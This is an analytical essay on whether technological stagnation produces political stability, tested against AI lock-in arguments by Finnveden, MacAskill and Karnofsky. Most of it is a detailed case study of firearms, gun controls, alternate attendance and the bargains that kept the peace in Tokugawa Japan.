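# Did Slow Technological Change Make Old Societies Politically Stable?

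## The claim that an end to technological change would bring political stability

Some writers on the long-term future expect politics to become stable once there is nothing important left to invent. They think new technology is one of the main reasons governments fall and people's values change, so a world with no inventions to come should keep whatever political order it has by then. These writers mostly have in mind a world with advanced AI, so their expectation covers any *human–AI arrangement*, meaning a settled division of power, rights and resources between humans and advanced AI systems.

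Nobody has seen a world in which technological change has ended. The closest evidence comes from long-lived societies whose ways of farming, building and fighting changed slowly: Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), Egypt under the pharaohs, and the Byzantine Empire, which continued the eastern half of the Roman Empire until 1453. If an end to technological change would bring stability, a long period of slow change should have brought some too. It is hard to establish whether it did, because a society can be both technologically static and politically stable without either having caused the other.

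### The argument

The most careful statement of the claim is in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would let people deliberately build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They add, almost in passing, that the world's values might stabilise even without deliberate effort if four conditions all held: technological maturity, human immortality, a cheap and dependable way to give AI systems any chosen goal, and AI systems that are equally good at gathering power and resources whatever their final goals are. *Technological maturity*, a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the point at which civilisation has invented all major technologies,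 which here means those that could cause a large shift of power.

Maturity is therefore one of four conditions, and the claim is only that they "might" bring stability. The philosopher William MacAskill gives maturity a more independent role in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), as one of several developments that would each remove a source of disruption. He expects technological change to slow down well before maturity, as fewer discoveries remain to be made, so any stabilising effect could begin before then.

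Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. New technologies shift power between groups and change which values spread.
2. Such shifts upset political settlements.
3. At technological maturity no new technologies arrive, so these shifts stop.
4. Political settlements in place at that point should therefore last.

There is decent historical support for the opening step. Finnveden and colleagues point to agriculture, which led larger groups to live close together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and to the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. Forethought adds a military example. Castles and trench warfare each favoured defenders for a time, until new means of attack overcame them. If defence is stronger than attack when invention ends, nothing will come along to reverse that, and weak states could hold their ground indefinitely. (The same reasoning has an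 unwelcome twin, since an advantage for attackers would be just as permanent.)

The last step of the argument is weak because the earlier steps, even if true, show only that one source of upheaval has gone. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays on why this century may matter more than any other, suggests in *Weak point in most important century lock in* (2021) that another might remain, since governments could still attack one another however advanced their technology. He also describes how a world under military competition could keep changing as the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings gradually fill it, a process that requires no new inventions.

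The claim that an end to technological change would bring political stability needs a further premise, that technology lies behind most political upheaval, and the historical cases bear mainly on that premise. Its importance can be shown with the *hazard rate* of a state or ruler, which is the chance that one which has lasted until now ends in the next year. When the rate is constant, the average lifetime is one divided by the rate, so a state with a hazard of 1% a year lasts a hundred years on average. Small hazards from separate causes roughly add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that new technology accounts for 0.2 of that one percentage point, and that invasion, disputed successions, famine and everything else account for the remaining 0.8. An end to invention would then raise the average lifetime from 100 years to 125. If technology accounted for 0.9 of the point, the average would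 rise to a thousand years.

Some inventions help preserve political settlements, so the premise that new technology upsets them also needs qualifying. Karnofsky thinks technological progress has already greatly increased how many people and how much territory a government can control. MacAskill expects better forecasting, and better protection against disease, flood and drought. A technologically mature world would have all these aids, and no new technology to upset it. A Bronze Age kingdom had only the slow pace of change, so its fall would be good evidence that slow change isn't enough for stability, but weak evidence against the claim that technological maturity would bring it.

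Francis Fukuyama's 1989 article "The End of History?" held that the evolution of political institutions ends in liberal democracy and a market economy. Ten years later, in The Independent's *The end of history?* (1999), he stood by that conclusion about the available alternatives but called the argument behind it fundamentally flawed. He now said that science drives history and has no end, and that biotechnology would soon alter human nature. This implies that history can't end unless science does. It doesn't show that an end to science would be enough, or nearly enough, to end history, and anyone who expects technological maturity to bring stability needs that claim.

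### Cooperation under fixed rules

A related argument from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is that people learn to cooperate when the rules of their game stay the same. For example, a ruler and a powerful lord might face each other every year, each free to keep the peace or attack. If both keep the peace, each gets 3 points. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

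Repetition changes this. Let each side keep the peace until the other attacks, and attack for ever after. Write R for the yearly value of peace, T for the gain from a surprise attack, P for the value of mutual attack, and δ for how much next year counts relative to this one. Peace for ever is worth R/(1 − δ), while a surprise attack is worth T now and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Peace is the better choice when

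δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which with these numbers is 2/4, or 0.5. Two rivals with a δ of 0.6 can live in peace. Now a new siege gun raises the gain from a surprise attack from 5 to 9. The threshold goes up to 6/8, or 0.75, and the peace fails although neither side has become more aggressive. In practice it may fail sooner, because for some years after the gun appears nobody knows what the new payoffs are.

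This is a good reason to think that rapid invention makes cooperation fragile, but a weaker reason to expect peace from static technology. An invention can also lower the threshold for cooperation. Nuclear weapons, for example, made all-out war between great powers so ruinous for both sides that avoiding it became the better policy. Many other inventions, such as container shipping, barely change military incentives. A failed harvest or a new neighbour also changes the payoffs, even if technology stays the same. Finally, hostility can persist when the payoffs are fixed. If each side expects the other to attack every year, its best reply is to attack every year too, and this may continue however many times the situation is repeated.

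### What counts as static

Here, a *technologically static society* is one whose main productive and military techniques change little over several generations. Societies fit this definition to varying degrees.

The definition leaves out new ways of organising people, which Finnveden and colleagues include when they speak of technology "in a broad sense". The narrow sense is better for a test against history, because a society that never devises a new tax, court or chain of command has stable institutions more or less by definition, and we would learn nothing from finding that they were stable.

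Technology can stand still because rulers restrict it although more could be invented (a *chosen freeze*), or because a society has reached technological maturity and has nothing important left to invent (*exhausted progress*). The biologist E. O. Wilson had a chosen freeze in mind when he replied to Fukuyama's second thoughts. The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again* reports that he suspected moral argument would stop people from remaking the human genome, apart from gene therapy and minor enhancement. Finnveden and colleagues consider a much wider freeze, in which an institution halts all technological progress so that it never meets a situation it cannot judge by its original values. They note that the institution might not survive if it stopped too early, for instance because it could not get off the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

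No past society had exhausted technological progress, since people have kept inventing things. Some chose something like a freeze on new technology, while in others people made few discoveries without any ban. A freeze can end if enforcement fails or if a neighbour who ignores it attacks with better weapons. A standstill could last longer if progress were exhausted, because it would need no enforcement and no neighbour could develop better weapons.

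### What counts as stable

"Stability" is the harder word to define. The encyclopedia entry *Political Instability, Indices of* defines instability in three ways: a tendency for regimes or governments to change, the amount of upheaval and violence, and frequent changes in basic policies such as property rights. Modern indices often combine several of these. The World Bank's *Political Stability and Absence of Violence/Terrorism* indicator draws on ratings of orderly transfers of power, armed conflict, violent demonstrations and social unrest, among others. A combined measure may be adequate for an investor comparing countries this year, but it hides too much in a comparison across centuries, where it is better to treat four things separately.

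*State survival* means that a state continues to exist as an independent power. *Institutional continuity* means that the same offices, laws and ways of choosing rulers persist. *Ruler security* means that rulers leave office by natural death or under established rules, rather than being overthrown. *Internal peace* means that civil war and large armed revolt are rare. Byzantium survived as a state for many centuries but lacked ruler security, since rivals and armies overthrew many of its emperors. Calling it simply "stable" or "unstable" would obscure this difference.

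The writers on the far future care most about whether the same values continue to prevail, which none of the four quite captures. MacAskill says this matters much more to him than whether a particular person or regime persists. Institutional continuity is the closest historical measure, but it is imperfect because of *drift*, which is gradual change in who holds power or in what institutions do, without any single decision to change them. An office can keep its title and ceremonies for centuries while the real power moves to someone else.

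*Lock-in* happens when some important feature of society becomes very likely to last for a very long time. Karnofsky uses the term to mean that features such as who rules or which ideology dominates stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature is locked in when it could once have turned out in many ways in the long run, but far fewer outcomes now have any real chance. Forethought prefers their definition, partly because it covers a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, which changes constantly but only within a narrow range.

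Under any of these definitions, the time spans are far longer than the historical record. Finnveden and colleagues reserve "global value lock-in" for cases that last at least millions of years. If the hazard rate is constant, a state that lasts a thousand years on average has a yearly rate of one in a thousand, while an average lifetime of one million years requires a rate of one in a million. Historical evidence can show whether slow technological change lowers the hazard rate, but it cannot show the rate falling a thousand times further.

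### Four readings of the same case

Suppose a society's techniques barely changed for two centuries, and the society was stable in at least one of the four senses over the same period. There are four ways to interpret this.

Stagnation may have caused the stability, as the argument from maturity requires. If so, technology should have slowed before politics calmed, and any new techniques that did appear should have been followed by trouble from the people they strengthened. More static societies should also have been less likely to collapse in any given period than others of similar size with similar neighbours. Stable states whose technology changed quickly count against this explanation, as do technologically static societies that collapsed. The static societies that collapsed are likely to be numerous, because nearly all premodern societies were technologically slow by modern standards,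 including the many that fell, so slow change cannot explain why a few lasted.

Stability may also cause technological stagnation. Secure rulers can ban, license or ignore inventions with little risk, and a long peace removes most of the demand for better weapons even without a ban. If this is what happened, stability should come before stagnation, and there should be techniques that people knew and let lapse. If the rulers acted on purpose, there should also be decrees or licences. Both this explanation and the previous one can be true, since a regime could become secure by other means, restrict technology, and be safer as a result. A decree against guns proves only that the rulers thought guns were dangerous to them, so separate evidence is needed to show that they were right.

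Perhaps a third factor, most obviously isolation, produced both political stability and slow technological change. An island or a valley behind deserts has fewer invaders to fear and fewer rivals whose weapons it must match. If isolation caused both, they should begin and end with it. Isolated societies should also be stable even when they are inventive, and exposed ones should be unstable even when their technology is static. How a society's stability ended is usually poor evidence for or against this explanation, because foreign armies, goods and techniques tend to arrive together.

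A famous long-lived state may simply have been lucky. If a hundred states each had a 1% chance of collapsing every year, about eight would still be standing after 250 years, and historians might look for causes of their durability where there were none. A name like "pharaonic Egypt" can also make a state seem longer-lived than it was, by covering several separate political orders and the breakdowns between them. The only real check is a list of states compiled without regard to how long they lasted, including the brief and obscure ones. If technologically static societies on such a list fell as often as the others, the famous survivors were probably just lucky.

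## Tokugawa Japan: what happened to the guns

From 1603 to 1868, the heads of the Tokugawa family governed Japan from Edo (now Tokyo) as shoguns, or military rulers, while the emperors in Kyoto reigned with little power. The daimyo, regional lords under the shoguns, ran their own domains and kept their own warriors in return for loyalty.

People in Tokugawa Japan kept their guns, but they came to make fewer of them and hardly improved them. In a popular but mostly wrong account, they became very good at using firearms and then gave them up for more than two hundred years of peace. If that were true, it would be the clearest case in history of a society choosing to freeze a technology, and it would suggest that rulers can become safer by halting a dangerous one. The reason they hardly improved their guns bears on whether slow technological change produces political stability or follows from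 it.

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers landed on the southern island of Tanegashima in 1543 with matchlocks, guns that fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. Japanese soldiers already knew simpler gunpowder weapons. Japan was in the middle of more than a century of civil war, and the lords adopted matchlocks quickly. Smiths were making copies within two years. In 1592 the Date family, lords of Sendai in the north, raised a force of 250 for an invasion of Korea, including 100 gunners. For the campaign of 1600, which brought the Tokugawa to power, the family raised a force of about 2,700, including 1,200 gunners.

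### Perrin's thesis

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, described what came next in his book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to the Nippon Foundation, he learned as a soldier in the Korean War that a Japanese army had reached the Chinese border centuries earlier with the most advanced weapon of its day. He wondered why the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, were famous for swords instead.

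His answer was that they had turned against the gun. Watt (1979) summarises the argument in *A Giant Step Back*. Samurai spent their careers mastering the sword, bow and spear, and they resented peasant recruits who could kill them after a little training with a matchlock. So from about 1603 the rulers made gunmaking a government monopoly and permitted only a tiny output, until guns fell out of use. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that on this account the rulers in effect abolished guns without ever officially banning them.

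Perrin thought Japan disproved the common belief that any technology, once developed, will inevitably be used. He also thought a society could be prosperous and civilised without growth. Watt liked the book but doubted both conclusions, since the episode took place in a feudal country closed to most foreigners, during a long peace, when a weapon is much easier to give up.

### Guns in the villages

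Specialists in Japanese history had a more basic objection, that the Japanese had not given up guns at all. They made this argument mostly in Japanese, and few people outside the field noticed. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, brought their findings together for English readers, relying mainly on the historians Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei. She also lists Tsukamoto among the Japanese critics of Perrin's book, and David Howell as a historian abroad who refuted it. By 2018, people on both sides of the American gun debate had been citing Perrin for years, some to show that gun control works and others to show that it requires a dictatorship.

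Accounts usually begin with the "sword hunt" of 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who had nearly finished unifying the country, ordered farmers to hand over their weapons. The first article of his order covered swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms. The second listed only swords and short swords, and his officials acted as if only the second applied. A list of what they collected in Kaga province has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. A 1590 list from Senboku has 26 guns and almost 3,000 blades. Hideyoshi's government also issued orders letting farmers keep guns to shoot boar, deer and other pests.

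Enomoto concludes that the main purpose was to separate warriors from farmers by controlling who could wear a pair of swords in public. Even that rule varied from place to place. In 1633 Hosokawa Tadatoshi, the lord of Kumamoto in the south-west, ordered ordinary farmers to carry short swords and penalised those who didn't.

Hosokawa also counted the guns held by farmers in some major parts of his domain. They had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, a rise of a third in the years when, on Perrin's account, guns were disappearing. In Matsumoto, in the central mountains, farmers held more than 1,000 guns in 1687 and the domain's warriors held 200. On Shiiba mountain in the south, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836. Enomoto also compares the 158 authorised guns that farmers in the small domain of Mibu held in 1863 with the 80 that its lord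 had to keep ready for the shogun in 1633. The figures are 230 years apart, so they show little about who had more at any one time.

One episode is especially hard to reconcile with a policy of disarmament. During the revolt of 1637–38 in and around the Shimabara peninsula, farmers used guns against government troops. Afterward, the lord of one rebel district confiscated 324 firearms from the survivors. The shogunate dismissed him for letting the revolt happen and chose a successor, who gave the guns back in 1639.

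Most villagers held their guns under licence, as farm tools. Officials distinguished between hunters' guns, a small number of guns for self-defence, and guns for frightening animals off the crops, which farmers were supposed to fire without live ammunition. In principle a farmer's gun belonged to the lord, and the domain kept the register, but the villagers controlled the guns day to day. Enomoto describes one village that refused to let a man use his gun for another year because the others thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted. Elsewhere villagers sealed a gun that nobody used any more. The shogunate severely punished the use of weapons on people. From 1610 a village that took up bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water could expect the authorities to kill everyone in it.

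The rules became stricter in the second half of the seventeenth century. In 1661 the shogunate told lords and magistrates in the region around Edo to license hunters and confiscate all other guns. In the 1680s the fifth shogun, Tsunayoshi, extended similar controls to the whole country. In Matsumoto, officials inspected 1,040 guns, probably in the 1687 count, and confiscated 500. In the much larger domain of Kishū, they confiscated about 8,000 and left about 7,000 with farmers and hunters.

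These confiscations are the best evidence for something like Perrin's thesis, and his critics tend to pass over them quickly. They show that the government wanted fewer guns in private hands. But they also show that many guns remained decades into a supposedly gun-free age, and that officials deliberately left thousands in place. Samurai Archives, an online reference work, estimates that roughly 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation at any one time.

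The counts come from only a handful of domains, some of them mountainous places where one would expect a lot of hunting, and they miss any guns that people hid. Neither problem makes it plausible that Japan was almost free of guns, since hidden guns would only raise the total.

Perrin was wrong about the warriors too. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, found that they made marksmanship one of the traditional martial arts and carried guns in wedding and funeral processions. In the 1820s Johannes van Overmeer Fischer, a Dutchman at the trading post in Nagasaki, watched the city's governor set out to hunt with a great number of matchlocks, their fuses lit, and wondered whether it was a military exercise. Perrin cited John Rodgers, an American naval commander who visited Tanegashima in 1855 and thought that the islanders scarcely knew how to use firearms. lupusyonderboy quotes the passage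 at length in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post broadly sympathetic to Perrin. But a visitor's impression of a small island is poor evidence about the whole country, particularly when officials elsewhere were counting thousands of guns.

### Fewer guns, and few new ones

Perrin was on firmer ground about manufacture. Most of the evidence concerns two places, the port of Sakai, near Osaka, and the village of Kunitomo. (Kunitomo lies in present-day Nagahama, according to Japanese Wiki Corpus' *Kunitomo (国友)*, so historians who write of Nagahama's gunsmiths mean the same people.)

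In 1607 the shogunate ordered makers of guns and gunpowder to move to Nagahama and to get its approval before filling any order. According to lupusyonderboy, the commissioner in charge approved almost nothing except the shogun's own orders, and the shogun paid the smiths even when they made nothing. The pay was low, and many smiths switched to making swords. By 1673 the government had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks in one year and 334 small ones in the next, an average of about 194 guns a year. For most of the eighteenth century the order was for 35 large and 250 small. Other accounts give almost the same numbers as totals for multi-year periods, which would make output far smaller.

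Sakai's smiths, by contrast, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, with a peak of 3,883 in 1653. This boom came decades after the controls of 1607 and the end of the civil wars. The most likely explanation is that farmers and hunters were buying guns, because the authorities now recognised lawful reasons for them to own one.

Production then fell steeply from its 1650s level. Published figures for 1688–1704 differ tenfold, at about 500 guns and fewer than 50, but the fall is steep on either figure. If both are yearly totals, the higher one is easier to believe, because Sakai still had 67 gunsmiths in 1695 and they could hardly have lived on less than one gun each a year, though repairs may have brought in some money. By 1715 only about 20 gunsmiths were left.

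These numbers probably overstate the fall in national output. Provincial smiths took over much of the rural trade, while those at Kunitomo and Sakai were not permitted to accept private orders until 1731 and 1746 respectively. Some lords evaded the controls. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a guide from the Japanese government ministry MLIT, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then set up a gun works in his own domain.

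Gun designs changed slowly. Kunitomo's smiths made barrels narrower and lighter and started using screws in the firing mechanism. But they didn't switch to the flintlock as European gunmakers did, which lights the powder with a spark from a flint instead of a burning cord. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643, and smiths occasionally made one, but the matchlock remained the standard gun for another two centuries.

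Japanese gunners may have had a sensible reason to keep the matchlock. It may have had less recoil, which helps a careful shot, and Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, notes that they valued individual sharpshooting, while European armies relied on massed fire. By the 1860s, however, the matchlock had fallen far behind newer guns. Hoya cites an 1865 contest in front of the lord of Satsuma, in which a matchlock master and his best pupils shot from 200 yards at a metal target about three feet across. They mostly missed, and their few hits left faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle then sent every bullet halfway into the metal.

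### Restriction or lack of demand

Scholars disagree about whether the shogunate stopped improvement on purpose or people lost interest in better guns once the wars were over. Alexander Astroth argued in 2013 that it was deliberate, and that because the controls kept the daimyo from getting firearms at home or from abroad, the shogunate had no need to make more for itself. The historians Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman attribute the change to peace. Lorge thinks that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant in Japan. Totman, reviewing Perrin, wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended", and added that they had become a needlessly expensive and clumsy way for the samurai to deter anyone.

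A fair amount of evidence supports Astroth. The shogunate appointed a commissioner to watch the gunsmiths and paid them to sit idle, which it wouldn't have done if it had merely lost interest in guns. The timing also supports him. Gun production fell most sharply at the end of the 1660s and in the early 1670s, after the shogunate introduced licensing around Edo, and again around 1700, after Tsunayoshi extended the controls to the whole country. If peace alone had ended demand, the sharpest fall should have come soon after 1615, when the Tokugawa destroyed their last serious rivals at Osaka, but output at Sakai rose in that period.

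But this evidence is about how many guns people could buy, and it doesn't explain why nobody bothered to make better ones. The shogun needed no commissioner's permission to equip his own troops with flintlocks. Yet when a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721, it remained a curiosity, even though Yoshimune was keen to revive his government's military spirit. The obvious explanation is that he had no enemy against whom a better gun would have made a difference.

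The shogunate's response when an enemy appeared supports this. In 1855, two years after Commodore Perry's American warships arrived, it planned to make 10,000 guns of a recent Dutch pattern at Yushima in Edo. Hoya reports that gunnery teachers working under contract produced 8,000 of them by 1861. The smiths of Nagahama would have needed more than forty years to make that many at the rate of the standing order of 1673.

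Astroth and his opponents agree more than they seem to. He says the shogunate stopped making guns because the daimyo couldn't threaten it, so he too attributes the change to a lack of demand. They disagree about why the daimyo were no threat. Lorge and Totman point to the end of the wars, and Astroth to the controls that kept the losers from rearming.

### A model of war and invention

*Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (Hoffman 2012) presents a model that allows for both explanations. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian, wanted to know why Europeans improved guns, fortresses and armed ships further than anyone else, although the Chinese had invented gunpowder weapons. He argues that European rulers were competing in something like a tournament, and that weapons improved because the rulers kept using them.

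In the simplest version two rulers each decide whether to arm for war. The winner takes a prize worth *P*, which may be land, trade or glory, and the loser gets nothing. Any ruler who enters pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. Each then chooses how much to spend on winning, *z*₁ for the first ruler and *z*₂ for the second. Every unit of spending has a political cost, *c*₁ or *c*₂, because taxes provoke revolts and nobles resist giving up revenue. The second ruler is the one with the higher political cost, if they differ. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending, so the first ruler can expect

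*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*,

and the second can expect the same with his own costs. When each has made his best reply to the other, total military spending comes to

*z*₁ + *z*₂ = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

The second ruler, whose costs are higher, then expects to gain *P* × (*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂))² from fighting, before he pays the fixed cost. He will stay out if that is less than *b*. Rearranging this gives Hoffman's condition for war, which is that both rulers fight only if

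*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)².

War is therefore more likely when the prize is large, armies are cheap to set up, and the two rulers find it about equally hard to raise money.

Hoffman treats invention as a by-product of spending. In his model, each unit of spending is a random draw from the improvements that the knowledge of the time makes possible. Rulers who spend more get more draws, and if nobody spends, nobody learns anything. Rivals copy whatever worked, so the best draw becomes the new standard.

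Suppose that *b*, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are all 1 and that the prize is 8. The prize is above the threshold for war, which is 1 × (1 + 1)², or 4, so both rulers fight. Together they spend 8/2, or 4, and each has an even chance of winning. If a draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between no improvement and the maximum, the best of four draws will average 80% of the maximum.

If one of the rulers is removed, the other still spends 1 to set up his army, but he collects the prize of 8 unopposed and is 7 ahead. He spends nothing on fighting, so there are no draws and weapons stay as they are.

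The rival doesn't have to disappear completely. Leave him in place, but suppose that the stronger ruler restricts his access to weapons and drains his treasury, so that his cost *c*₂ goes up from 1 to 2. The threshold for war is now (1 + 2)², or 9, which is more than the prize is worth. He stays at home, spending falls from 4 to 0, and learning stops just as it did when he was gone. This is roughly what Astroth thinks the Tokugawa did to the daimyo. (The application to the daimyo is an extension of the model. Hoffman himself treats the shogun as a ruler with no rival left.)

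Hoffman thinks that the conditions for improvement held in Japan before 1603. Warlords fought constantly, relied heavily on guns and were near enough to copy one another. He credits them with discovering volley fire, in which ranks of gunners take turns so that the shooting hardly pauses, about twenty years before Europeans did. However, Hoya notes that historians now doubt the most famous example, at the battle of Nagashino in 1575. After unification, the shogun had no domestic opponent. A war abroad would have needed a powerful navy, which means a large *b*, and Hideyoshi's failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s had shown how large. Fighting and military invention stopped, and tax revenue gradually fell as a share of farm output. In France, meanwhile, an infantryman's effective rate of fire rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750, as flintlocks and bayonets replaced matchlocks and pikes.

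Hoffman says the shoguns didn't ban firearms, but kept their own and required the lords to have them. He also says they disarmed the population, but the village registers contradict this. The mistake does little damage to his argument, because farmers licensed to scare boar with guns weren't competing to rule Japan.

Hoffman's model fits Japan well, but the outline of Japanese history was familiar long before he built it, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Political costs also can't be observed directly, so Hoffman infers them from tax revenue where he can and, for Japan before 1603, from the size of the armies. Eighteenth-century India is a better test, because there the model's predictions differ from those of the simpler theory that competition is enough to produce innovation. India had constant wars and a lively market in weapons, so under the simpler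 theory its rulers should have been inventors. They mostly adopted European innovations instead. Hoffman argues that the prizes they fought for were too small, and the political costs too high, for them to spend very much.

Eloranta (2016), reviewing Hoffman's later book on the subject, found the model persuasive but less all-encompassing than Hoffman suggests. He thought Hoffman neglected how rulers paid for their wars, even though cheap loans gave some European states a great advantage, and gave too little weight to natural resources. These objections are serious for an explanation of European conquest, but they matter less for the Tokugawa, who had no war to finance.

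Although peace ends invention in the model, running out of inventions doesn't bring peace, because the condition for war doesn't depend on how much is left to invent. Hoffman doesn't discuss this implication. In the example, if two rulers with the same costs fight in every generation for the same prize, the best weapon after ten generations will on average have come about 98% of the way to the limit, yet each generation still spends 4 on war, as the first did. Galleys, the oared warships of the Mediterranean, are one such case in Hoffman's own history. They had reached the limits of improvement not long after they acquired heavy guns in the early sixteenth century, but the Ottomans and the Russians kept putting resources into them.

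### Which came first

In Japan, political order came before the decline in gunmaking, which counts against the idea that stagnation made the country stable. Guns were spreading and tactics were changing while three successive warlords were ending the civil wars. Some historians think guns helped them by favouring standing armies and rulers who controlled their territory directly. The revolt of 1637–38 was the only serious fighting in the two centuries after 1615, yet Sakai's gun output was still growing in the 1650s.

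Farmers in many domains had more guns than the warriors did, so peace didn't depend on a lack of guns either. For most of the period, villagers and lords kept to an informal understanding that they would not shoot at each other.

The important change around 1600 was that one family had defeated all the others. Isolation must also be part of the explanation for the peace and the stagnation, since the sea made foreign wars expensive and, from the 1630s, the shogunate limited foreign trade to a few closely watched partners. But isolation alone can't explain them, because Japan had been just as much an island in the sixteenth century, when its lords fought one another for generations and took up the gun faster than almost anyone.

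The history of the guns therefore supports the view that stability causes stagnation, partly through deliberate restriction. Having beaten their rivals, the Tokugawa had little use for better guns and good reason to keep them from others. The restrictions may in turn have made them more secure by making rebellion harder, as in the example above. It is hard to tell from the guns alone how much the restrictions helped, because the shoguns also held the daimyo's families hostage in Edo and limited the castles that the daimyo could build.

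## Tokugawa Japan: what kept the peace and what ended it

Between 1615 and the 1860s no lord went to war with the Tokugawa, and no shogun lost his office to a coup. Slow technological change can't fully explain this stability, because technology had also changed slowly under two earlier lines of shoguns, and both had fallen. The second lost control of the country in the Ōnin War of 1467–77, which began more than seventy years before the matchlock reached Tanegashima. The lords then fought one another for about a century. Unlike their predecessors, the Tokugawa made it very hard for lords to rebel and let those who kept the peace live fairly comfortably.

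### Hostages, budgets and stipends

The Tokugawa shoguns controlled the daimyo mainly through *sankin kōtai*, or alternate attendance, which the third shogun, Iemitsu, wrote into law in 1635 after years of looser practice. A daimyo usually had to spend every second year in Edo, attending the shogun. His wife and most of his children lived there permanently, in effect as hostages, as Vaporis explains in *Lordly Pageantry* (2005). A lord who rebelled from his own domain would have left his family in the shogun's hands, and a lord in Edo was far from most of his troops. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads searched for guns being brought into the city and for women trying to leave it.

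Attendance was also very expensive. From the early eighteenth century the domains kept 250,000 to 300,000 people in Edo, 20% to 30% of the city's population. In the 1688 budget of Tosa, a large domain on Shikoku, the lord's journey took about 8%, his Edo mansion 36%, and repayments to merchants in Osaka and Edo 26%, according to Samurai Archives. *Constraining the Samurai* (Steele, Paik and Tanaka, 2017) cites an estimate that in the nineteenth century the lord's residences and the samurai who staffed them took about two-thirds of Tosa's revenue. The two sources may not count the same expenses, so they don't prove that the burden grew. Either way, a lord had little money left to prepare for war.

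It is less clear that the shoguns meant to impoverish the lords. They repeatedly limited the size of retinues. Under the rules of 1721, the lord of a domain rated at 100,000 *koku* (a koku is roughly the rice one person eats in a year) could bring only three or four horsemen, twenty warriors on foot and thirty attendants. Smaller retinues were cheaper, so these limits suggest that draining the lords' wealth was not the shoguns' main aim, although the shoguns also had an obvious interest in keeping armed men out of their capital. Lords spent heavily partly because a small procession lowered their standing among their peers.

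Shoguns could also move a lord to another domain or confiscate his land. Iemitsu confiscated land from 46 lords, more than any other shogun, according to *Taking up the Gun* (Keith, 2008). The first Tokugawa shogun, Ieyasu, had placed dependable lords among those he distrusted, so that a rebel would face hostile neighbours before the shogun's army. The lords he distrusted included the Mōri of Chōshū and the Shimazu of Satsuma, both in the far west and still powerful after their defeat in 1600.

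Other rules made it harder for such lords to combine or rearm. The shogunate barred them from forming alliances or arranging strategic marriages between their families, and it restricted their castles and the building of large ships. Expelling the Portuguese in 1639 and confining the Dutch and most Chinese traders to Nagasaki also cut the western lords off from most of the foreign trade that might have paid for a rebellion.

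The samurai depended on the lords much as the lords depended on the shogun. A warrior with his own estate could feed and arm men against his lord. But by the Tokugawa period most samurai lived in castle towns, and in some domains as many as 90% of a lord's vassals drew stipends that the lord could stop.

*Bureaucracy and Army in Tokugawa Japan* describes a shogunate with neither the organisation nor the finances to govern the whole country, so it settled for a tacit bargain. Lords set their own taxes, ran their own courts and kept their own armies, and the shogunate overlooked a good deal of neglect as long as they made a show of obedience and kept any disorder out of sight. In 1675, for example, it had to repeat its gun-licensing orders of 1661, presumably because some lords hadn't carried them out. Lords already largely had the independence they could have won by rebelling, and a rebellion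 would have put their families and domains at risk.

Lords became more secure after the middle of the seventeenth century, when the shogunate began removing fewer than one of them a year. Confiscating domains had proved dangerous because it left the fallen lords' samurai without masters. EBSCO's *Edo Rebellions* recounts that after Iemitsu died in 1651, Yui Shōsetsu, a teacher of military science with many followers among these men, planned a rising. The authorities discovered the plot. Soon afterwards, the shogunate made it easier for a dying lord without a son to adopt an heir, so that fewer domains would lapse and fewer samurai would lose their livelihoods.

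### Strong government before guns

Some of these devices were older than the Tokugawa, and the beginnings of the stipend system were older than the matchlock. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) uses the order of events in Japan to test the historian Geoffrey Parker's theory that guns and cannon forced European states to raise larger armies, and that paying and supplying those armies forced them to govern better. It is hard to tell which came first in Europe, because guns and strong government developed together over centuries, but well-made matchlocks reached Japan at a known date, 1543. If Parker's theory is right, large infantry armies and effective government should appear in Japan well after that date. If strong government came first, both should be visible before it.

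Morillo finds that some Japanese lords had built strong governments and infantry armies before guns arrived. By 1491 Hōjō Sōun, a warlord in eastern Japan, was keeping conquered land under his own administration and using its income to pay for his army. Another lord, who died in 1481, is said to have advised buying a hundred cheap spears rather than one famous sword for the same price. Rulers like these surveyed land, issued law codes and moved their warriors off their estates. Morillo argues that massed infantry needs drill, and that only a government with money and authority can keep enough men together long enough to drill them. When guns arrived, such lords could simply give them to some of their bowmen.

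The evidence that change came before guns were common is better for government than for armies. Morillo admits that hard figures are scarce for the decades after the Ōnin War, and the domain armies of 10,000 or more that he cites date from around 1559 and later. His argument depends on guns being rare in battle until the 1560s, but one lord had ordered 500 matchlocks by about 1550. Still, a few hundred guns can hardly explain armies of that size, and the changes in taxation and law clearly began earlier.

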